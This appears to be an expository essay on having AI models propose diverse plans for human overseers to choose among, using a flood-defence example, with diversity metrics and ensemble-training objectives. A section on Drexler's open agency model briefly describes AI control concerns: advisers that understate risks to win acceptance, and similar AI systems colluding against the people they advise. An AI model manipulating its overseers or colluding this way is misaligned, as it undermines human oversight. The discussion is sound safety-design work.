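# Generating different AI plans for people to choose from, and what learned judges do to the variety

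## Letting people choose among plans proposed by AI

An AI system can help with a decision without making it. The system proposes several plans, and a person picks one and takes responsibility for the result. People who work on AI safety are interested in this arrangement because a person makes the final decision even when the system knows far more about the subject. It works only if the plans differ in ways that matter to the person choosing, and if those differences remain after a first round of filtering. Usually a second AI model does this filtering by scoring the plans and passing on a handful.

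Suppose a city lies on a river that floods. Its council asks an AI model for protection plans, and the model writes 100 of them. A second model ranks them. The council sees the top five, debates them and votes for one. Each plan is a *candidate*, all 100 are the *pool*, the top five are the *shortlist*, and the council is the *overseer*, the party that makes the choice and is responsible for it.

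### From 100 plans to one

The work has four stages: generate, score, shortlist, choose. Variety can drop out at any of them.

A language model asked for a plan draws one at random from a *probability distribution*, which is a set of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1 (for a fair coin, 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails). Suppose that for this city the model's distribution puts 60% on higher levees, 25% on restoring wetlands upstream, 10% on buying out the homes on the lowest ground and 5% on a channel that takes high water around the city. Wording and engineering details vary endlessly, but the plans fall into these four groups. Each group is a *mode*, a cluster of similar answers that holds much of the probability. A pool of 100 independent draws will almost certainly contain a channel plan, since the chance of missing it is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6%. If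 the channel's share were only 0.5%, the chance of missing it would be about 61%. A channel plan missing from the pool can't be added later, because the judge and the council can only work with the plans in the pool.

Nobody on the council will read 100 plans, so a *learned judge* scores them. Two kinds are common. A *reward model* is trained on people's comparisons of answers until the answers they preferred tend to get higher scores. It might give a levee plan 7.1 and a buyout plan 6.4, without reasons. A *language-model judge* is a language model instructed to grade plans, for instance by marking each out of ten for cost, safety and feasibility. Either kind can reduce the choice between a plan that sacrifices one neighbourhood to spare another and a plan that taxes everybody a little to a comparison of two numbers. Comparing the plans this way settles a trade-off that it is the council's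 job to debate.

*Best-of-n selection* then keeps the highest-scoring candidate out of n, or the highest few, which in this example means five out of 100. The rule ignores what is already on the list, so five versions of one levee can fill it. This can happen even if the judge's bias is not extreme. Suppose the pool holds 60 levee plans and 40 others, and the scores within each group follow the same bell curve. An unbiased judge would shortlist three levee plans on average, while a judge that scores levee plans one standard deviation higher would shortlist about 4.7.

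The council then chooses a plan. People, too, can lose the benefit of variety if they read only the first plan or rely on a summary that obscures the differences between plans.

### What shapes the pool

The percentages in the flood case would come from the model's training. A language model first learns to predict text, and so picks up some of the range of plans that engineers, campaigners and city planners have written down. *Post-training* is all the training after that, which uses example answers, human preferences and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the people who supply the preferences slightly prefer levees, post-training can make the model consistently favor them.

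The usual measure of how far such a shift has gone is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For a new distribution P and an old one Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum running over all outcomes x. Say the model used to propose levees half the time and something else the other half, and now proposes levees 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

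The measure depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping P and Q gives 0.737 bits for the same pair. If a model drops the second option altogether, its divergence from the starting distribution is exactly 1 bit, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the starting distribution produces that option half the time and the new one never does. Developers commonly use the first direction as a penalty in reinforcement learning, to keep the model close to the *reference model* it started from. That penalty stays finite even when the model drops an option entirely, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

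Using more than one model is an obvious remedy. An *ensemble* is a set of models, called *members*, that each answer the same request. If one member always proposes levees and another always proposes wetlands, the council gets one of each. A *mixture* combines the same two models into a single distribution by choosing a member at random, with fixed weights, to provide each answer. If the weights are 80% for levees and 20% for wetlands, five draws contain no wetlands plan about a third of the time.

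Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep intellectual breakthroughs should come from epistemically diverse groups of AI agents working together, rather than from a single superintelligent agent. They draw on work about complex systems, organisations and the philosophy of science. Their argument depends on agents that think differently, but models from different developers may be more alike than expected.

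### Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler's 2023 online essay *The Open Agency Model* compares two pictures of advanced AI. In the first, a single agent plans and acts in pursuit of its own goals. Its plans may be unreadable from outside and in effect secret, and the people trying to control it face a powerful and possibly deceptive opponent. In the second, which Drexler calls an open agency, people supply goals as prompts and generative models return diverse proposals. Diverse and independent critics help people compare them. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, on a schedule and a budget, while monitors report back and prompt revisions. Most of the proposals are discarded, which Drexler treats as routine because language models already produce varied outputs that nobody uses.

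The work is divided by role, and very capable models could fill every role. Drexler is thinking of long projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and is content to leave driving and board games to single agents.

Drexler's case for safety addresses four standard worries. The first is corrigibility, meaning whether a system accepts correction. An agent with goals of its own may defend them, whereas a planning model takes each new goal as another prompt. The second is interpretability. He points out that a plan has to be written down before other systems can execute it, so people can (with caveats) read it too, and they have good reason to reject a plan that is badly explained. The third is that open-ended goals may give an agent reason to gain power in secret, while bounded tasks come with limits on time and money. The fourth is that people may get only one chance to set the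 goals of a dominant agent, whereas they can keep redirecting a collection of separate systems. Overall, he claims only that separating the roles should make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and failures less catastrophic. Somebody could still build a dangerous agent, and Drexler says that preventing this may take a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve.

An adviser whose success depends on results has a motive to get its advice accepted, if necessary by understating the costs and risks. To remove that motive, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed optimising each option for what it would achieve *if* the client accepted it. That value does not depend on how likely the client is to accept, so the system gains nothing by persuading them. Offering options with different mixes of cost, benefit and risk also means the system does not have to guess how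 the client weighs one against another. Drexler warned that competition may still favour systems whose advice is merely appealing. Reward models fit poorly with his proposal for the same reason, because they are trained on which answers people like and so largely measure appeal.

Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) argues that variety among the systems themselves also makes collusion harder. A few similar systems that communicate freely could plausibly collude against the people they advise. This is harder for many systems with different histories, opposed objectives and limited communication, and a single critic that refuses to go along may be enough to disrupt it. By that standard, 100 samples from one model are a poor safeguard even if the plans look different. A later essay in the same series, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the division of labour: competing models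 propose plans, people with AI advisers choose among them, and specialised systems do bounded tasks.

In the comments under the 2023 essay, one reader argued that Drexler had made the single agent look worse than it need be, since a developer can also give that agent a time limit and a budget. The same reader doubted that good parts guarantee a good whole, citing misaligned corporations made up of good people. The reader also considered a written plan weak evidence of honesty unless someone examines the model's internal activity while it writes. Another reader asked whether Drexler's arrangement would be fast or cheap enough to compete. A defender guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times the hardware to run, and thought this acceptable wherever users have to answer for the consequences.

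None of this addresses the assumption that matters most to the flood council, which is that generative models will produce diverse plans. Drexler writes that "generation of diverse plans is by nature a task for generative models", and the rest of the scheme depends on this. His essay gives no way to check whether the proposals differ, or whether the critics preserve those differences.

### How much a choice conveys

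One commenter argued that generating many proposals and selecting one supplies little of the value in Drexler's model, because the choice conveys little about what the overseer wants. Choosing one of k plans conveys at most log₂ k bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one of k equally likely possibilities. People need time to read proposals, so the commenter took four billion, or roughly 2³², as a generous upper limit on how many anyone could compare. Choosing among that many conveys about 32 bits, or 4 bytes, while the commenter estimated that a proposal for an advanced task holds at least kilobytes of information.

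The flood council is far below that ceiling. Its choice among five plans conveys at most log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. Narrowing 100 plans to one takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, so the judge supplies the other 4.3. By this count, the judge does nearly twice as much of the selecting as the council members, who are accountable for the result. Each doubling of the pool adds another bit to the judge's share without increasing the council's.

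The commenter proposed repeated feedback instead, in which people say which of two approaches is better and their answer is used to generate the next two. Each answer conveys up to one bit, so comparing four billion approaches in pairs would yield up to two billion bits, instead of the 32 from a single choice. The advantage shrinks with fewer plans. Someone who reads 100 plans could convey up to 50 bits in pairs and 6.6 in a single choice, but someone who reads only four could convey two bits either way. Even with four plans, pairs let people steer what is generated, because the second pair can take account of the first answer.

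The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison with kilobytes is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of a flood plan is hydrology, costings and construction detail, about which the council has no particular preferences. Two bits can settle a lot if they answer the question the council cares about, such as whether to wall the river in or give it room. An overseer can also convey up to 6.9 bits by ranking all five plans, and more by writing down a reason. Still, the objection shows that one choice can decide only a few questions, so much depends on which plans are on the list.

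Near-copies make matters worse because log₂ k is only the maximum information that a choice among k plans can convey. If all five plans describe the same levee in different words, the council can still pick one, and recording the pick still takes 2.3 bits. But the pick doesn't reveal whether the council wanted levees or wetlands, because it would have been equally arbitrary either way. If one of the five were a wetlands plan instead, and both wishes were equally likely beforehand, the choice would convey exactly one bit. The three surplus levee plans would only add reading time. Feedback on pairs has the same weakness, since people asked to compare two near-copies can only answer arbitrarily. k should therefore count only plans that differ in some way the council cares about. This is the idea behind the *effective number* of candidates, which is the number of fully distinct plans that would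 show as much variety as the plans offered.

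## Measuring how different the candidates in a set are

To count the plans that really differ, the council needs a rule for comparing two plans. Researchers use several, which can give conflicting results on whether a set of answers is varied. Most come from work on stories, jokes and chat replies, and not all of them suit plans.

### Comparing words and meanings

The measures that need the least computation count word sequences. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words, and the *distinct-n* score of a set is the number of different n-grams in it divided by the total number. The plans "Raise the levee by two metres" and "Make our existing flood bank 200 centimetres higher" contain 12 two-word sequences, all different, so the pair gets the top score of 1 even though both describe the same plan. Swapping north and south in "Build the levee on the north bank and buy out the homes on the south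 bank" gives a plan in which a different neighbourhood loses its homes, but both versions contain exactly the same two-word sequences, so the second adds nothing to the number of different ones.

Longer texts also repeat themselves more, which lowers the score. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used a version that corrects for length, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD):

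EAD = U / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T])

Here U is the number of different sequences, T is the total number of sequences, and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is the average number of different items in T random draws from V items. The correction adjusts for length, but the score still depends only on wording.

Embeddings are meant to get past wording. An *embedding model* turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The mean pairwise distance of K texts is

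D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

with the sum running over all pairs. Two descriptions of one levee should now score close to zero. But two long plans for the same river, city and budget have a great deal in common, and one different decision may barely move the vector.

Another problem with averaging is that each new kind of plan raises the score less than the one before. If a large set divides evenly among m completely different kinds, the mean distance is about 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

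Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on three components of diversity. *Variety* is the number of categories in a set, *balance* is how evenly the items are spread over them, and *disparity* is how far apart the categories are. The researchers built series of datasets in which one component increased while the other two stayed fixed, then checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several others, and its average correlation with the right order was about half as high on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data. Graph Entropy did best on the Wikipedia sentences, with an average correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect ordering). The Vendi score, explained below, reached 0.77. No measure responded to only one component, and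 some results changed with the embedding model. The datasets each held 10,000 items, so the ranking may not carry over to five plans for one river.

A third approach is to look for contradictions. A *natural language inference* classifier takes two sentences and estimates the probabilities that one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, averaged the result over all pairs of answers and subtracted that average from 1. A score near 0 means the answers imply each other, and a score above 1 means they conflict on balance.

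This measure suits opinions better than plans. "Build a levee" and "restore the wetlands" don't contradict each other, since a city could do both, but two copies of the same levee plan contradict each other if they give different costs. The classifier was also trained on single sentences, so the researchers compared candidates sentence by sentence, the first with the first and so on. Two plans that make the same points in a different order could therefore look different.

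### Counting kinds of answer

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures how many different kinds of answer a language model gives. It treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as different. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and kept 100 for testing. To sort k answers into classes, they use the classifier to compare each new answer with a randomly chosen member of each existing class. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. The score, distinct_k, is the number of classes.

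The score is easy to understand, since a 2 for a shortlist of five means the council has two kinds of plan. Its weak point is the classifier, which agreed with the human labels on 79% of the test pairs according to the paper's main text, and on 71% according to its appendix. If the classifier got 21% of comparisons wrong, independently and equally often in both directions, ten copies of one answer would count as about two classes on average, and ten different answers as only about five. Errors like these would make a varied model and a repetitive one look more alike than they are.

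NoveltyBench also has a *utility* score that accounts for quality. It assumes that a reader continues to each next answer with probability 0.8, and it gives no credit for an answer of the same kind as an earlier one. Five copies of a plan rated 10 out of 10 would score about 3, while five different plans of that quality would score 10.

Another option is to ask a language model which of two sets is more varied. Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, showed GPT-5.4 two sets of 16 answers to the same problem and asked which used a broader range of methods. They told it to ignore wording, formatting, variable names and minor errors. Being able to specify which differences matter is an advantage when comparing plans. But the verdicts are coarse. GPT-5.4 declared a tie on almost two-thirds of 500 mathematics problems. A verdict also only ranks one set against another,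 so the council still wouldn't know how many kinds of plan it had.

### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) takes the idea of an effective number from ecology. Ecologists can measure a population's diversity as exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the Shannon entropy, where pᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to species i. Four equally common species have an entropy of ln 4, so their effective number is 4. If one species makes up nearly the whole population, the effective number is close to 1.

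Plans don't come sorted into species, so Friedman and Dieng start from similarities. For n plans they fill an n × n matrix K with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. Each plan has a similarity of 1 with itself. They then divide the matrix by n and find its *eigenvalues*, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches certain special directions. Provided the similarity function meets a technical condition (it must be positive semidefinite, as cosine similarity is), none of the eigenvalues λᵢ is negative. They add up to 1, because the diagonal of K/n holds n entries of 1/n. They can therefore take the place of the species' shares:

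Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

with 0 ln 0 counting as 0. If the plans do fall into clean groups, identical within each group and completely different between groups, the non-zero eigenvalues are exactly the groups' shares and the formula reduces to the ecologists' one.

Suppose a set of four plans contains two copies of a levee plan and two of a wetlands plan. Each pair is half the set, so the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The entropy is ln 2, and the score is 2.

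Now suppose all four plans differ, but every pair has a similarity of 0.8. When every pair among n plans has the same similarity s, each row of K adds up to 1 + (n − 1)s, which gives one eigenvalue of (1 + (n − 1)s)/n. The other n − 1 eigenvalues are all (1 − s)/n. Four plans therefore give one eigenvalue of 0.85 and three of 0.05. The entropy is 0.138 + 0.449 = 0.587, and the score is about 1.8, so by this measure these four plans have slightly less variety than two plans with nothing in common.

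With fifty such plans, the large eigenvalue is 0.804 and the other 49 are 0.004 each. The entropy rises to 1.258 and the score to about 3.5 because many small differences add up, although every pair is as similar as before. This makes it risky to compare sets of different sizes. A pool of 100 plans with pairwise similarities of 0.8 scores about 4.1, and any five of them score about 1.9. Someone who compared the pool with a judge's shortlist of five might blame the judge for the drop, but five plans drawn at random would score the same. The fair comparison is between the judge's shortlist and random shortlists of the same length.

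The Vendi score also depends on how features are combined, which the mean distance can fail to reflect. Suppose two decisions matter, levee or wetland and north bank or south bank, and the similarity of two plans is the share of decisions on which they agree. One list has two copies of a levee on the north bank and two of a wetland on the south bank. Another has all four combinations. The mean pairwise distance is 0.67 for both lists, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.8 for the second, which lets the council choose the bank separately from the type of defence.

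For a shortlist, a count of kinds is sometimes more useful than the Vendi score. Four copies of a levee plan and one completely different wetlands plan have a Vendi score of 1.65 rather than 2 because the set is lopsided, but one sound wetlands plan is enough to give the council that option. Lopsidedness matters more in the pool, where a rare kind has fewer chances of reaching the shortlist. For both the shortlist and the pool, if the embeddings don't capture the decisive difference between two plans, the Vendi score won't reflect it.

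### Variety that comes from mistakes

Some of the variety in a model's answers comes from errors, and losing that variety does no harm. A model that solves a problem in one way and fails at it in ten gives very varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this variety from variety among correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured the mean pairwise embedding distance among all the answers (D_a) and among only the correct ones (D_c). The gap between D_a and D_c reflects variety that comes from errors, while a fall in D_c means that the correct answers have become more alike. For example, if training lowers D_a from 0.30 to 0.12 and D_c from 0.10 to 0.08, narrowing among correct answers accounts for 0.02 of the 0.18 lost, or about 11%.

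The share of lost variety that came from narrowing among correct answers varied widely by task in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published versions from each stage of training. It was less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 38% on a second programming set, 57–64% in mathematics, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions.

The judge's verdicts in Ahmadi and colleagues' experiment changed similarly when only correct answers were compared. On 44% of programming problems, GPT-5.4 judged a base model's answers more varied than those of a version with extra training, and on 15% it judged them less varied. Among correct answers only, those figures were 34% and 31%, so much of the base model's lead apparently came from its wrong answers. The comparison of correct answers is imperfect because it leaves out problems that either model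 never solved, and the more accurate model has more correct answers in which to show variety.

Flood plans have no answer key, so computing D_c requires some other test of which plans are sound. Engineers could check whether each plan stays within budget and holds back a flood of a given height. Using the learned judge's score as the test would hide the judge's own biases. A judge biased against wetlands would mark wetlands plans as unsound, and their disappearance would then count as the removal of errors.

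### When the measures disagree

Researchers widely use word-based, embedding-based and judge-based measures, but *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) notes that there has been little discussion of whether they agree. They can disagree badly. Karouzos and colleagues compared the base version of Olmo 3 with the finished Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, on WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts. EAD, the word-based score, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who saw only EAD would conclude that training had made the stories far more varied.

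The researchers attribute this to the trained model using varied vocabulary and phrasing to express much the same content. A second reason may be that EAD pools the words of all the stories, so it also penalises repetition within a single story. A model that stops repeating itself within stories will score higher even if its stories are no more different from each other. The Vendi score fell too, from 6.9 to about 2.6, but it used the same embeddings and so isn't independent confirmation. The finished model's contradiction score was 1.12, which means its stories still conflicted with each other on balance.

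### How well the measures match human judgment

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether diversity measures detect differences in content when wording gives no clue. They asked crowd workers to write sets of replies with either high or low diversity of content, and encouraged varied wording in both. In one example, somebody asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The five replies in the low-diversity set all mean "not much", while those in the high-diversity set range from "nothing" to "pretty much everything". Human raters clearly distinguished the two kinds of set, but distinct-n did not. Measures based on neural networks did better than word counts but much worse than people.

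The same researchers varied *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Word-based scores closely tracked temperature, so the researchers concluded that it mostly changes the form of the answers. A council that raised the temperature to get more varied plans might get the same levee described in different words.

*Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) reports that simple overlap scores did correlate strongly with human ratings of stories. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Tevet and Berant's result, because they kept differences in wording from standing in for differences in content. Stories with different plots usually differ in wording too, so overlap scores can rank them correctly without measuring plot.

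The most useful test for plans is in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025). Eleven people labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as meaningfully different or not, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with several automatic measures. They also tried language-model judges that had been told what counts as a difference for each type of task, for example plot or genre for a story and strategy for a design problem. Fifteen of the pairs answered open design problems, such as "design a room for comfort and minimal energy consumption", and these are the closest in the test to flood plans.

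| Measure | Correlation with people, all 105 pairs | Correlation, 15 design pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| File compression | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Guided judge, GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Guided judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Guided judge, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The guided judges scored highest in both columns. With only 15 design pairs, the difference between 0.83 and 1.00 could come from a single verdict, so the table can't show which judge is best. The gap between the guided judges and the vocabulary measure is harder to attribute to chance. Evidence on judges that rate whole sets is more limited. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compared its judge with people on just 18 prompts, and the judge agreed with them on most.

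Human ratings have flaws too. In Tevet and Berant's pilot studies, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality and struggled to rate sets of more than ten replies. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), one method's stories scored only 1.8 out of 5 for quality, and people rated their diversity lower, relative to other methods, than the automatic measure did. The paper suggests that the poor quality may have lowered the diversity ratings. Partly to avoid this problem, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) took its diversity ratings from a language model and had people check them. This makes large tests practical, but a measure that does well in them has mainly matched a language model's ratings.

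### Which measure fits plans

None of these tests used long plans that read alike but differ in one decisive step. Automated planning, the branch of AI in which programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal, has measures that compare plans by their steps. Its programs work from a formal description of what each action requires and changes. The simplest distance is the fraction of all the different actions in two plans that the plans don't share. If two flood plans have 20 steps each and share 19, they contain 21 different steps in total, so the distance is 1 − 19/21, or about 0.1.

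Other distances are based on what the actions do. A *causal link* records that one step provides something a later step needs, as when buying a farm provides the land for a wetland. Two plans with identical actions have different causal links if the farm is used for a wetland in one and a levee in the other. A planner can also compare *visited states*, the situations a plan passes through. If the two 20-step plans first differ at step 3 and the effects last, 18 of their 20 states differ, so their distance is 0.9, compared with 0.1 when measured by actions.

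The state distance seems right for decisive steps, since lasting effects are usually what make a step decisive. But it works only if two states count as different whenever any fact differs. If the distance is the share of facts that differ, one flooded neighbourhood among hundreds of facts about the city again adds only a tiny amount. Someone also has to translate a written plan into formal actions, and may lose the decisive detail in doing so. Computer programs are easier because software can break them into parts automatically, as Karouzos and colleagues did to compare the structure of correct programs.

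A simpler approach is for the flood council to list the decisions it cares about before any model writes a plan: which bank gets the levee, who has to move, and who pays. A language model can record each plan's answers, and people can check a sample. The Vendi score can then use the share of matching answers as the similarity between two plans, much as Friedman and Dieng compared shapes and colours in their toy examples. The two plans that swap north and south would agree only on who pays, so their similarity would be a third even though their wording is almost identical. Jain and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this to work, since their judges were also told which kind of difference to look for.

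The list can still leave out something important. If it has no question about whether a plan closes the hospital road, two plans that differ only in that will count as copies. Reading a few pairs scored as identical is an easy way to find such gaps.

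## Formal analysis: objectives that spread an ensemble or mixture over different modes

The simplest way to fill a pool is to sample one model repeatedly. If 70% of a model's flood plans are levees and 30% are wetlands, four independent samples will all be the same kind about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴ = 0.248). Rarer kinds take many more samples to find. If a kind makes up 5% of the model's plans, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and it takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. For a kind with a small share p, the same 95% chance takes about 3/p samples.

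Replacing the single model with an ensemble doesn't help if the members learn separately from the same data. Language models first learn by *maximum likelihood*, which raises the probability they give to the examples in their training data. Ideally, a model learns to copy the *target distribution*, the spread of answers that the data came from. All the members have the same target, so four well-trained members each propose levees 70% of the time. If each proposes one plan, all four plans are of the same kind about a quarter of the time. If each gives only its likeliest plan, the council gets four levee plans.

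Members start from different random weights, so they make different mistakes, but nothing in this training assigns levees to one and wetlands to another. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Multiple Choice Learning for Training Diverse Deep Ensembles*, checked which member of such an ensemble did best on each image in a classification test. For every class of image, each member was about equally likely to be the best.

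### Winner-takes-all training

Members have a reason to divide the modes if the training objective rewards the set for its best answer. Abner Guzman-Rivera and two co-authors proposed this in 2012 under the name *multiple choice learning*. Their reasoning suits the flood council: somebody will pick the best answer from the set, so a bad answer costs little as long as another one is good. For K members that give probabilities to texts, the *winner-takes-all* loss is

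L_WTA = −E[ maxₖ log p(x | c; θₖ) ]

Here c is the request, x is an answer from the training data, θₖ stands for the weights of member k, and E is the average over training examples.

Each training step starts with one request and one example plan. Every member computes the log-probability of the whole plan, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Training then adjusts only the member with the highest total, so that it gives the plan a higher probability.

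Small differences grow under this rule. Suppose member A starts by giving levees 52% and wetlands 48%, while member B gives each 50%. When a levee plan comes up, A wins and moves to, say, 55% levees. If a wetlands plan comes next, B wins because it gives wetlands 50% and A now gives them 45%, so B moves towards wetlands. Each win makes the next win of the same kind more likely. The 2012 method trained every member to completion before reassigning the examples, and repeated this several times. Lee and colleagues reassigned them at every step, which made their training five times faster.

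The loss is closely related to the ordinary loss of a mixture. Let p₁ to p_K be the probabilities that the members give to one plan. The largest of these is at least their average and at most their sum:

(1/K) Σ pₖ ≤ maxₖ pₖ ≤ Σ pₖ

The average on the left is the plan's probability under an equal-weight mixture of the members, and the sum on the right is K times that average. Taking logarithms, averaging over the examples and changing signs gives

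L_mix − log K ≤ L_WTA ≤ L_mix

where L_mix is minus the mixture's average log-likelihood. Letzelter, Malard and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple Choice Learning of Low-Rank Adapters for Language Modeling*, use the left-hand inequality to show that the winner-takes-all loss can't fall more than log K below the entropy of the target distribution.

The two losses are equal when all members are identical. They differ by log K when each plan has a non-zero probability under only one member. Dividing up the plans can therefore lower the loss by at most log K relative to the mixture, which is 2 bits per plan for four members.

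### Members that never win

The same feedback that separates members can also let one member shut out the rest. If one member is slightly better at everything when training begins, it wins every example and keeps improving while the others learn nothing. The ensemble is then in effect a single model, with levees making up the usual 70% of its plans. Ensembles built from an existing language model are especially prone to this because their members begin as near-copies. Letzelter, Malard and colleagues build theirs by adding a separate *low-rank adapter*, a small set of trainable weights, for each member to one frozen model. This avoids training K full models, but it doesn't by itself prevent one adapter from winning every example.

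One fix, *relaxed* winner-takes-all, gives the losers a little training too. The winner learns from the example with weight 1 − ε, and the other members share the remaining ε equally. As a result, the specialists never become pure. With two members, ε = 0.1 and the 70/30 data, the levee specialist settles at about 95% levees, but the wetlands specialist settles at only 79% wetlands because it also trains slightly on the more common levee examples.

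*Annealed* training starts with nearly equal weights and gradually concentrates them on the winner. Member k learns from the example with weight

qₖ = pₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

where the temperature τ falls during training. If two members give a plan probabilities in the ratio 4 to 1, their weights are 0.67 and 0.33 at τ = 2, and 0.94 and 0.06 at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches zero the winner gets everything.

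Long texts need a higher starting temperature than one would expect from these numbers. If one member gives each of a plan's 500 words a probability just 1% higher than another member does, the whole plan is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, times as probable under the first member. At τ = 1, the second member would get less than 1% of the training, so the method would behave like plain winner-takes-all from the start. At τ = 5, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27.

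Keeping the weights equal throughout training doesn't solve the problem. In *COMPOTE*, Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes and colleagues (2026) did this with a shopping recommender that had several members, and all the members ended up giving the same predictions. The temperature has to fall early enough for the members to separate but late enough for all of them to have learned something. The analysis doesn't determine the schedule in advance.

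### Losing the true frequencies

When the members do divide the data by kind, the council sees one levee plan and one wetlands plan, with no sign that the training data contained more than twice as many levee plans as wetlands plans. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method implicitly treats the members' regions as equally probable, whatever their true shares. The recommender in *COMPOTE* has a similar problem. With four members, a product that 50% of customers buy next and one that 30% buy can each have a member that predicts only that product. Both products then get the top score of 1, so the scores no longer show which is more likely to be bought.

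For a shortlist this is partly a benefit, since the council wants to see the less common plans. But it would also want to know whether a plan represents a third of engineering practice or a single eccentric proposal. The solution is to train an extra output for each member, a *score head*, whose value γₖ estimates how often member k wins on requests like this one. Its loss is −log γₖ when member k wins and −log(1 − γₖ) when it loses. If the member wins a fraction P of the time, the average loss is lowest at γₖ = P, so the head learns the true share.

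A developer can use the learned weights in two ways. One is to sample members in proportion to their weights, which restores the 70/30 mixture and its one-in-four chance that four plans are all of the same kind. The other is to take one plan from each member and print the member's weight beside it, which keeps both the variety and the information in the weights. The language-model version by Letzelter, Malard and colleagues doesn't have these weights yet, though they suggest adding them.

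### How much variety K members can add

The variety of a mixture has two sources: variety within each member and differences between members. Entropy separates them exactly. Let member k have distribution pₖ and weight wₖ, and let p̄ = Σ wₖpₖ be the mixture. The mixture's entropy is

H(p̄) = −Σₖ wₖ Σₓ pₖ(x) log p̄(x)

Replacing log p̄(x) with log pₖ(x) − log[pₖ(x)/p̄(x)] splits this into two parts:

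H(p̄) = Σₖ wₖ H(pₖ) + Σₖ wₖ D(pₖ‖p̄)

The first part is the weighted mean of the members' entropies. The second is the *mutual information* between member and output, which measures how much a plan reveals about which member wrote it. Naming one of K members takes at most log K bits, so the second part can't exceed log K.

Two different ensembles can have the same mixture entropy. If one member always proposes levees and the other always proposes wetlands, the mean entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If both members propose each kind half the time, the mean entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. Both mixtures have an entropy of 1 bit. But if the council takes one plan from each member, it gets both kinds every time in the first case and only half the time in the second.

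Measured in effective numbers, a mixture of K members has at most K times the variety of its typical member. Doubling the number of members raises this limit by one bit. Eight members can cover a target with 32 equally common kinds only if each produces four kinds on average. Unequal weights lower the limit. Two members weighted 80% and 20% can add at most 0.72 bits, which multiplies the effective number by 1.65.

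In theory, adding members also increases overfitting only slightly. Castres Saint Martin and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the winner-takes-all loss can be on new data than on training data. The bound includes a term proportional to √(ln K / n), where K is the number of members and n is the number of examples, so going from 2 members to 16 only doubles that term. The bound requires a minimum probability for every possible answer. It also concerns the best member's fit, so it doesn't guarantee that the members stay different on new requests.

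A more serious limit is that the winner-takes-all loss is lowest when the members win equally often. At its best, the training makes the members' distributions disjoint, and each member matches the examples it wins. The loss is then the average of the members' entropies, weighted by their shares of wins. By the identity, this equals the target's entropy minus the mutual information, which for disjoint members is the entropy of their shares. That entropy is highest when the shares are equal. Castres Saint Martin and colleagues prove that at the optimum the members divide the possible answers into separate regions, each member reproduces the target within its own region, and the regions split the probability as evenly as possible.

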